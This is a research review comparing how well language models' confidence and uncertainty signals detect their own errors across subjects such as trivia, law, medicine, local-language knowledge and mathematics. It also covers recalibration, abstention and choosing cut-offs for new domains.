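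Science and technology remained the weakest topic for every model when a better grader scored the answers. Cacioli's original grader often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers. With the better grader, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its ratio fell from the highest of the four to the third highest.

The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it appears, because all four answered the same 634 questions and any errors in the answer key would affect them all. For example, a chemical or a species often has several names, and if the key omitted any of them, some confident correct answers would be marked wrong. Nobody has checked whether this happens more often in science than in history.

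### How far accuracy varies

In TriviaRoomQA, Mosolova and Seddah report the most detailed results on accuracy by subject, though they did not test uncertainty. They ran 30 open-weight models on all the French questions, which have four options each. History and geography had the highest average scores, and music, films, people and news were among the lowest. On those last four categories combined, 18 of the 30 models got fewer than half the questions right. Ministral 8B was 27 percentage points less accurate on music than on history, and the larger Aya Expanse 32B was 17 points less accurate.

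How obscure a question seems to people doesn't always match how difficult it is for models. All 30 models gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant.

Mosolova and Seddah also gave five French speakers questions on the six topics that were easiest for the models and the six that were hardest. On the hardest topics, the people did gradually worse from beginner to expert level, while the models were close to chance at every level. Five people are too few for firm conclusions, but if the pattern holds, difficulty ratings written for people are a poor way to match two domains for difficulty when testing a model.

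### Discrimination on more specialised questions

A model that knows less about a subject could also be worse at recognising its errors there. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested this on three question sets, which it ordered from general to specialised. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MMLU covers academic subjects, and MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams. The paper tested five models, from Ministral 3 with 3 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and computed nine confidence scores for each. The table gives averages over the five models.

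| Measure | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 54% | 47% | 31% |
| AUROC of P(True) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| AUROC of length-normalised probability | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| AUROC of each model's best score | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Accuracy fell sharply, but discrimination did not. Kapikiran and colleagues base this conclusion on the best score for each model and question set, which inflates the results somewhat because they chose that score using the same questions. The results for P(True) alone, which don't involve this selection, show the same pattern.

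The averages don't show how results changed within each model. The best AUROC for Ministral rose from 0.62 on TruthfulQA to 0.74 on MedMCQA, while GPT-4.1's fell from 0.71 to 0.67. The choice of signal mattered more than the domain for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Its P(True) was close to chance on all three sets, but its length-normalised probability reached 0.74 on MedMCQA.

The question sets differ in more than how specialised they are. TruthfulQA's questions tend to draw a particular wrong answer, whereas the medical questions mostly test whether someone has learned the material. MMLU and MedMCQA are multiple-choice sets, but the prompt printed in the paper has no place for the answer options. If the models did not see the options, they may have failed some questions because "Which of the following" makes no sense without a list. The study is good evidence that uncertainty measures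 can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones even when its accuracy is low, but it does not compare medicine with other subjects under equal conditions.

### Calibration on local knowledge

Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,306 general questions and 841 about facts specific to one of nine languages. The models' average F-score was about 75% on the general questions and 22% on the language-specific ones. Calibration was also much worse on the language-specific questions, with expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.13 to 0.50.

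Most of that rise follows from the drop in accuracy. If the models were overconfident in both domains, ECE is roughly stated confidence minus accuracy. With the F-score as an approximation of accuracy, mean confidence would have fallen from about 88% to 72% on the unfamiliar questions, while accuracy fell by more than 50 points.

The pattern is even clearer in KoSimpleQA, the Korean culture set by Ko and colleagues. HCX SEED 14B, from the Korean company Naver, did best, with 34% of its attempted answers right and an ECE of 0.62. Llama 3.1 70B had 16% and 0.71, and Qwen 3 32B had 11% and 0.82. Adding accuracy and ECE puts the models' mean confidence at roughly 95%, 87% and 93%, respectively. Ko and colleagues point out that calibration improves with accuracy, and these estimates suggest that this is largely because the models state high confidence whatever they know. The questions were also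 selected for difficulty, which by itself makes models look more overconfident.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) translated TriviaQA questions into Marathi, an Indian language, and had native speakers write 201 new questions about local events. This design came closer than the other study's to separating the effect of an unfamiliar language from that of unfamiliar facts, though neither study separates them fully. The models stated their confidence before answering and again after seeing their own answer. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

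| Model and time of the confidence request | English trivia | Same questions in Marathi | Local Marathi questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation made little difference to GPT-5.4 and a moderate difference to Claude, but both did much worse on local questions. The facts therefore seem to matter more than the language. Kale warns that the local questions differ in other ways. For instance, native speakers graded them by hand and gave partial credit, while a matching procedure graded the rest.

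Discrimination worsened less than calibration did on local questions. For confidence stated after answering, GPT-5.4's AUROC fell from 0.606 on English trivia to 0.579 on local questions, and Claude's fell from 0.703 to 0.616. With only 201 local questions, both drops could be due to chance.

Jiang and colleagues found that language had a larger effect. Translating the general questions into English cut ECE from 0.13 to 0.06. Translating the language-specific questions lowered it only from 0.50 to 0.48, which again suggests that missing facts are the main problem.

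### Abstention

The Omniscience Index reflects both what a model knows and how willing it is to answer. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives no points for refusals. In the November 2025 results by Jackson and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Smaller models also did better in some domains than in others. Grok 4 Fast, for example, ranked seventh in the science domain and sixteenth overall.

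A model can get a high index by knowing more answers or by guessing less when it doesn't know. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer questions right than Grok 4 and GPT-5, but it also guessed less. Of the questions each model did not get right, GPT-5 answered 81% incorrectly, Grok 4 64% and Claude 48%. The models declined to answer the rest or got them only partially correct.

The published chart of domain results sets its colour scale separately for each domain, from the best model to the worst. Readers can therefore see which model does best in law, but not whether models in general are more reliable in law than in health.

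The models have changed completely since the results by Jackson and colleagues, in which the highest score was 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on it, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The domain leaders that Jackson and colleagues found are therefore no longer a guide to choosing a model.

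The newer models also differ in how often they give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, and its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it did not get right, which, together with its score, implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. A user might prefer Fable 5.1 if they can easily check the answers, and Gemini otherwise.

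Language affects abstention more than it affected calibration in Kale's test. When Ko and colleagues translated their Korean questions into English, the share that HCX SEED 14B declined rose from 6% to 45%, and the share it got right fell from 32% to 9%. With reasoning turned on, it declined fewer than 1% of the English questions and got 15% right. Many of the refusals therefore came from the way the model handled English questions, and it could have answered some of the questions it declined.

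### Recall against reasoning

Cacioli suggests in the *Atlas* that a model either knows a legal or medical fact or doesn't, and its confidence may clearly show which, while a chain of plausible steps can make a wrong answer seem right. Sychev and colleagues' results on biology and mathematics fit this idea, but other tests found the reverse. All the scores in the table are AUROC values.

| Test | Signal | Recall | Reasoning |
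|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlas*, mean of 33 models | Stated confidence | 0.703 | 0.655 |
| Sychev and colleagues, Qwen 72B | Token entropy | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Kale, GPT-5.4 | Stated confidence, after answering | 0.606 | 0.751 |
| Kale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stated confidence, after answering | 0.703 | 0.791 |

Kale's recall questions come from TriviaQA, and the reasoning questions are mathematical problems from an online forum. The disagreement is most likely because Kale's models wrote out their reasoning and then judged the result. Written reasoning may reveal a doubtful step, but a model that has to name a letter at once has no steps to check. Claude's AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.500 before it answered to 0.791 afterwards, while on trivia it rose only from 0.656 to 0.703.

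Part of the gain could be an artefact of Kale's 450-token limit on replies, which may have cut off some long solutions. A model can easily give an unfinished solution low confidence. On logic puzzles, writing out an answer instead lowered Claude's AUROC from 0.767 to 0.695.

Kale's scores for trivia are also unusually low. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports a score of 0.937 for a Claude Sonnet model's stated confidence on 99 audited TriviaQA questions. Grading errors could explain the whole gap between that score and Kale's 0.703 only if more than half of the answers that Kale's procedure marked wrong were right. That is possible for a very accurate model, but the small sample and the different prompts probably contribute too.

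Whether uncertainty measures work better on recall or reasoning can depend on the measure, even within one model. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) tested the same model on trivia from TriviaQA and school mathematics from SVAMP. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.787 on the trivia and 0.841 on the mathematics, while P(True) had 0.670 and 0.573. Calculations may go wrong in a different place each time, which scatters the answers and raises semantic entropy. P(True) may do worse on mathematics because a model that sees only a finished number has little basis for judging it.

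In Kale's test, both models were better calibrated on trivia than on mathematics or logic, with a lower ECE even where their AUROC was also lower. They stated high confidence throughout and were right more often on trivia.

### Rare facts

The accuracy results fit the idea that models are most accurate on what their training data repeats most often. HCX SEED 14B got twice as many Korean questions right as Llama 3.1 70B, a model five times its size. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had an F-score of 52% on the questions specific to Chinese, compared with 24% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ahead on average over the nine languages, but it also wrote the questions and graded the answers, which may have helped its average.

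This evidence is indirect because most companies do not disclose their training data. Mosolova and Seddah could search the training data of one open model, OLMo 3, and found that 21% of their topics appeared fewer than 100,000 times in a collection of 6 trillion tokens. They suggest that encyclopaedias and textbooks repeat historical facts, while facts about recent films or news appear less consistently.

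Rarity also explains much of the poor calibration on local knowledge, because accuracy falls while stated confidence stays high. Its effect on discrimination is less clear. A model that lacks most of the facts in a domain can still be less confident when it guesses than when it knows the answer. Kapikiran and colleagues found no overall decline in discrimination on specialised questions, and Kale asked too few local questions to establish one.

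### Answer types, few errors and faulty keys

None of these studies compares subjects while keeping the type of answer the same. Answer length can't explain the order of subjects in the *Atlas*, because every answer was a single letter. Answer length could have affected Cacioli's result on science trivia, because the signal there was the probability of the written answer. Science questions may also have more numbers and technical terms.

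Small numbers of errors make the *Atlas*'s scores imprecise, but they do not seem to explain the ranking of its subject groups. Excluding model-group combinations with fewer than ten errors, the mean AUROC was 0.754 for the applied group, 0.672 for natural science and 0.642 for formal reasoning.

Faulty answer keys are harder to dismiss as an explanation, because they distort results most where models make the fewest real errors. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 in both the applied group and the humanities, and the key wrongly rejects 3 right answers in every 100. At each group's average accuracy, these would make up 17% of the answers marked wrong in applied subjects and 38% in the humanities. The measured AUROC would then be 0.75 and 0.68, close to the 0.750 and 0.688 that Cacioli found. The match may be a coincidence, since the calculation uses averages over 33 models, and the lack of correlation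 between accuracy and AUROC within models counts against this explanation.

The same calculation fails for natural science and formal reasoning. Their accuracy lies between that of the applied group and the humanities, so it predicts an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.75, but the measured values were 0.662 and 0.655, respectively. Either the answer key has more mistakes in those subjects, or stated confidence is worse at identifying the models' errors there. Checking the answer key for questions where most models were highly confident but marked wrong would help show which explanation is right.

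## Using a signal where it has not been tested

An uncertainty signal that did well on trivia can still rank answers well in a new domain even if its probability scale and cut-off no longer hold. Suppose a legal publisher wants to use such a signal to screen a model's answers about contract law. The ranking holds if right answers still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The probability scale holds if 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are still right. The publisher may also show only answers above a confidence cut-off chosen to keep errors below 10%, and that cut-off still works if fewer than 10% of the law answers shown are wrong.

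### Leaving out a whole domain

A random split into training and test questions cannot show how a signal performs on a new domain, because both halves cover the same subjects. A researcher has to set aside every question from one domain and fit everything adjustable on the others, including the weights of a trained classifier, any recalibration and the cut-off. On the domain left out, AUROC measures how well the signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, ECE measures how closely its values match actual accuracy, and the error rate among accepted answers shows whether the cut-off still works. The researcher should report coverage with that error rate, since a cut-off that rejects nearly everything can meet almost any limit on errors.

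The researcher repeats this with each domain in turn and reports the worst result as well as the average. The signal could still do worse on a new domain. If six domains were tested and the new one is like a random draw from the same population, there is a one in seven chance that the signal will do worse on it than on any of the six.

In an invented example, the publisher has 1,000 graded answers about geography and music and holds out another 1,000 about law. The signal takes only three values.

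| Confidence | Geography and music: answers | Right | Law: answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 475 (95%) | 400 | 340 (85%) |
| 0.7 | 300 | 255 (85%) | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |

In geography and music, 17% of all answers are wrong, compared with 8.75% of those with a confidence of at least 0.7, so the publisher sets the cut-off at 0.7. Recalibration replaces the three confidence values with the observed accuracies of 95%, 85% and 50%.

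| Result | Geography and music | Law |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| ECE after recalibration | 0 | 0.21 |
| Coverage at the cut-off | 80% | 70% |
| Errors among accepted answers | 9% | 26% |
| Share of all errors rejected | 59% | 57% |

The ranking is as good in law as before, but the error rate is almost three times as high. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 would still leave an error rate of 15%, so no cut-off on this signal meets the publisher's limit in law.

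Most of the damage comes from law being harder for the model. Suppose right answers have the same spread of confidence in both places, and so do wrong ones, and only the accuracy changes, from $a$ to $a'$. By Bayes' rule, a calibrated confidence $c$ should then become $c'$, where

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}$$

With accuracies of 83% and 58%, the last factor is 0.28, and the formula turns 95%, 85% and 50% into 84%, 62% and 22%. These are close to the true shares of correct answers in law. To correct most of the scale, the publisher would need to know only the model's accuracy in law, which it could estimate to within about 10 points by grading a hundred answers.

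### Rankings that carried over

An early result on transfer between subjects was encouraging. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small Llama 2 and Mistral models on about 20,000 graded examples from 16 question sets to predict whether an answer was right. Almost none of the examples came from the social sciences, yet the predictions were about as good on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subject groups.

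To check whether their predictor was using the topic to predict errors, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the training with the model's answers replaced by wrong ones but the original grades kept, so that only the question was informative. This predictor did much worse than the one trained on the real answers, but as well as a classifier trained on hidden states, so the topic explains part of the success. The subject groups also all come from one exam-style question set. When the format changed, predictors trained on multiple-choice questions transferred less well to open-ended ones than predictors trained on open-ended questions did to multiple-choice ones.

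Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, measured ranking and scale separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight language models' answers to MMLU questions, with each answer marked right or wrong, then had it judge answers to TriviaQA questions.

| Predictor, tested on TriviaQA | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), no training | 0.839 | 0.155 |
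| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| Trained on MMLU, recalibrated on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The predictor trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as the one trained on TriviaQA, but its scores had to be recalibrated, as in the law example. This took about 700 graded TriviaQA answers. The comparison favours the MMLU predictor because it learned from eight models' answers, while the other learned from only one model's. The extra data may have hidden some loss in ranking. The predictor also takes each answer as input and can partly check it against its own knowledge, which would help less in a specialised subject where that knowledge is poor.

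In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to state better confidence values. They asked it each training question ten times, measured how much its answers agreed, and converted that agreement into the accuracy observed at that level. The training questions came from TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested the model on subjects left out of the training.

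| Test set | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Ranking improved on all three sets, but calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. Models tend to repeat popular misconceptions consistently, so a level of agreement that corresponded to 80% accuracy on the training questions may correspond to much lower accuracy on TruthfulQA. Law questions remained difficult to rank even after training.

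The gains from training a model to state its confidence as a percentage did not carry over to choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training on the choice did not improve the percentages. Training GPT-4.1 mini on both tasks gave the best ranking on new subjects, with AUROC of 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66 on the three sets.

### Rankings that reversed

Classifiers trained on hidden states have done worst on new material. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that classifiers trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of right and hallucinated answers. These scores are worse than chance (0.5), so an editor who checked the answers with the lowest confidence would have checked mostly right ones. Classifiers trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the hidden states did contain the information needed to separate right answers from hallucinated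 ones, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one that worked on TruthfulQA. The paper's remedy is to train on several datasets at once.

*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found similar reversals with features that compress the hidden states into one number. Classifiers trained on different sources sometimes ranked the same target answers in nearly opposite orders. A classifier given only one number mainly learns whether a high value means "right" or "wrong", and that can differ between datasets.

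Performance on new questions also depends on how much they differ from the old ones. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that trained classifiers did reasonably well on new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently when the domain changed, for instance from factual questions to mathematics. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested classifiers on a related task, detecting unanswerable questions. Classifiers trained on general questions without a known answer scored about 0.995 on questions of the same kind but 0.46 to 0.57 on unanswerable mathematics, so a high score within one dataset is not evidence that a classifier will work on another.

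Some researchers now test signals on data that differs from the training data. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) trains on all but one domain of programming problems and tests on the one left out. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) uses a series of training sets increasingly distant from the test set, ranging from the test set's own training questions to a single dataset for a different task. Unlike a test on one held-out domain, such a series can show roughly how distant the training data can be before a signal stops working.

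### Recalibrating on one dataset and using it on another

Platt scaling, a common form of recalibration, adjusts each confidence with two fitted constants, $w$ and $b$:

$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'}=w\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+b$$

The correction for a change in accuracy in the law example is the special case with $w=1$. AUROC stays the same for any positive $w$.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, fitted the constants of their confidence correction on one of three datasets (MMLU, TruthfulQA and the reading-comprehension set SQuAD 2.0) and applied them to the other two. A model then rewrote each answer with hedging words to match the corrected confidence. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from three small language models' ratings of how confident the new wording sounded. Averaged over five models, ECE fell in all six transfers for each of three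 starting signals.

In Yeh and colleagues' results, semantic uncertainty, which measures agreement among repeated answers, transferred about as well as token probability, although they conclude that semantic uncertainty transfers best. Averaged over the six transfers, semantic uncertainty lowered ECE by 44% and token probability lowered it by 45%. The confidence that readers would infer from the original wording lowered it by only 26%.

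Constants borrowed from another set sometimes worked better than constants fitted on the target set. Yeh and colleagues explain that this happens when the target set has little consistent miscalibration to learn from, and only if both sets are miscalibrated in the same direction. Most models are overconfident on most sets, so borrowing usually helps. But correcting for overconfidence would harm an underconfident signal, such as DeepSeek's probability of "True" on TriviaQA, by lowering it further.

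### Cut-offs chosen on other questions

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested cut-offs for 19 signals. They used 500 questions to set cut-offs that would reject a given share of the wrong answers, then measured the share actually rejected on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table shows the average gap between the intended and actual shares for Llama 3 8B, over all targets from 0 to 100%.

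| Signal | Cut-off from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

With a cut-off set on mathematics questions, P(True) missed its target by an average of 25 percentage points. Stated confidence missed by 17 points even with a cut-off set on TriviaQA, probably because the model gives so few different numbers that no cut-off matches most targets. Only four of the 19 signals, including semantic entropy, had an average miss below 10 points on both models with every source of cut-offs.

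These gaps understate the problem for someone like the publisher, because the share of errors that a cut-off rejects does not depend on how many errors there are. In the law example, that share barely moved, from 59% to 57%, while the error rate among accepted answers rose from 9% to 26%. Anyone who promises a maximum error rate therefore needs to measure it in the new domain. After grading 100 accepted answers, the publisher could be 95% sure that the error rate was below 10% only if at most four were wrong.

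### Questions with more than one right answer

Trivia writers avoid ambiguity, but users' questions often have several good answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested seven signals on 468 questions from one ambiguous set and 2,553 from another. For each question they estimated how often each answer should appear by counting the corresponding facts in English Wikipedia. A model's error is then the distance between this distribution, $p^*$, and the model's own distribution over answers, $p$:

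$$\text{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\sum_k p^*_k\ln\frac{p^*_k}{p_k}$$

One question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle. Wikipedia supports the answer "heat" 31 times, "fuel" 32 times and "oxygen" 25 times. A model that gives each answer a third of the time almost matches these proportions, at a distance of 0.006 from them. If "heat" were the only right answer, the same model would be at a distance of $\ln 3=1.10$. The model's answer probabilities are the same in both cases, so its semantic entropy is 1.10 in both, and no signal computed from those probabilities alone can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove this in general.

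On TriviaQA, the signals ranked the question with the larger error first in 65% to 91% of pairs, depending on the signal and the model. On the ambiguous sets, the range was 49% to 67%, where chance is 50%. Classifiers trained on hidden states also did worse on the ambiguous sets, although the proof does not cover them.

The target in this test differs from correctness. Someone who asks for one component of the fire triangle would accept any of the three, and Wikipedia's counts are a debatable standard for how often a model should name each. The results therefore do not show how well the signals find wrong answers to ambiguous questions. But a well-informed model varies its replies to such questions, and the results show why a cut-off set on trivia questions would withhold many good answers.

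### Long answers

A long answer can have a low sequence probability even when every token is likely. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.99, their product is 0.05. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) studied 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions by up to 20 models. The average response ran from 286 tokens on the easiest set to 2,403 on the hardest. A score that multiplies confidence over tokens was close to zero for nearly every response, whether right or wrong. P(True) was close to 1 for many models, and stated confidence clustered at a few high values.

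Only the consistency of the final answer across ten attempts stayed well calibrated. Müller and colleagues add that recalibration cannot fix a signal that has nearly the same value for every answer, because it can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Every task in their study ended in an option or a number that a program could compare. Essays and legal memos have no such final answer, and the study provides no evidence about them.

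To test uncertainty signals on texts with many claims, Bakman and colleagues had a model split each response into single claims and write questions that the claims would answer. The model then answered those questions, and the researchers applied the usual signals to the new answers. The signals worked better this way than when each claim was scored against the original question, but less well than on TriviaQA. They also did better on biographies than on a set covering 38 topics, though that gap is only suggestive because the researchers used just 50 questions from each set.

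### Altered prompts and earlier conversation

Trivia tests usually give the model each question alone, whereas a chatbot receives questions in the middle of a conversation. Bakman and colleagues placed three other questions and answers before each test question, either of the same kind or from another domain. Most signals ranked answers about as well as they did without the earlier questions. One or two typos in the test question also made little difference.

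An instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation did more harm, weakening many signals, especially those that use GPT-4o mini's token probabilities. Measures of agreement between repeated answers weakened less. Companies often write instructions about tone into their products, so an operator should test a signal with the exact instructions the product will use.

### Whether models act on their confidence

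An operator could avoid choosing a cut-off by letting the model decline to answer when it is unsure. This works only if the model's confidence controls its decision. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with four models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice. They first recorded each model's confidence with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain.

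GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these decisions far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence. If right and wrong answers each have a bell-shaped spread of confidence, keeping the same number of its most confident answers would have given an accuracy of about 94%. The prompt may have caused some unnecessary refusals because it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option.

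To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the hidden states of Google's Gemma 3 27B while it answered. They computed the average difference in hidden states between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases, then added it to the model's hidden states or subtracted it from them. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest change towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest change towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something in the hidden states controls abstention, but less clear evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the cases by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining, so the difference may partly represent the choice to abstain.

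The models only loosely followed confidence cut-offs stated in the prompt. GPT-4o abstained half the time when it was 80% confident, even though the prompt told it to answer if it was more than about 46% sure. With the same wording, Gemma almost never abstained until the required confidence reached 80%, and the researchers had to pick a better prompt from 20 paraphrases. A model's decision to abstain is therefore no substitute for a cut-off that a separate program applies to a recorded signal.

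### Is trivia a reasonable minimum test?

Trivia can serve as a minimum test because the questions are clear, the answers are short, and graders rarely disagree about them. If a signal cannot detect errors under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it on a legal memo, and checking this takes little effort. The signals that Tomov and colleagues tested all worked on TriviaQA but failed on ambiguous questions, as one would expect if trivia is the easier test.

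Signals that fail on trivia sometimes work elsewhere, so trivia is an unreliable minimum test. In Kale's experiments, GPT-5.4's stated confidence ranked answers much better on mathematics than on trivia, so requiring a high score on trivia would have ruled out a signal that was useful for mathematics.

Trivia can also make a signal look more reliable than it is on other tasks, which is the more dangerous error. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA, but Steyvers and colleagues measured only 0.52 on MMLU-Pro and 0.53 on GSM8K, both close to chance. Testing only on trivia can also lead a developer to choose the wrong signal. P(True) and token probabilities need almost no extra compute and often do acceptably on short answers, so the developer might choose one of them over repeated sampling and then apply it to long scientific answers, where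 Müller and colleagues found that both fail.

Trivia is thus useful for narrowing down the candidate signals, provided that signals with poor scores get a second test instead of being rejected. Choosing among the remaining signals requires graded answers from the domain where people will use the signal. A hundred graded answers are enough to estimate the model's accuracy and make a first check of a cut-off, and *From Signals to Transfer* found that 128 to 256 are often enough to train a simple classifier. An operator with fewer than a hundred can still use the signal to decide which answers to check first, but has no basis for promising an error rate.
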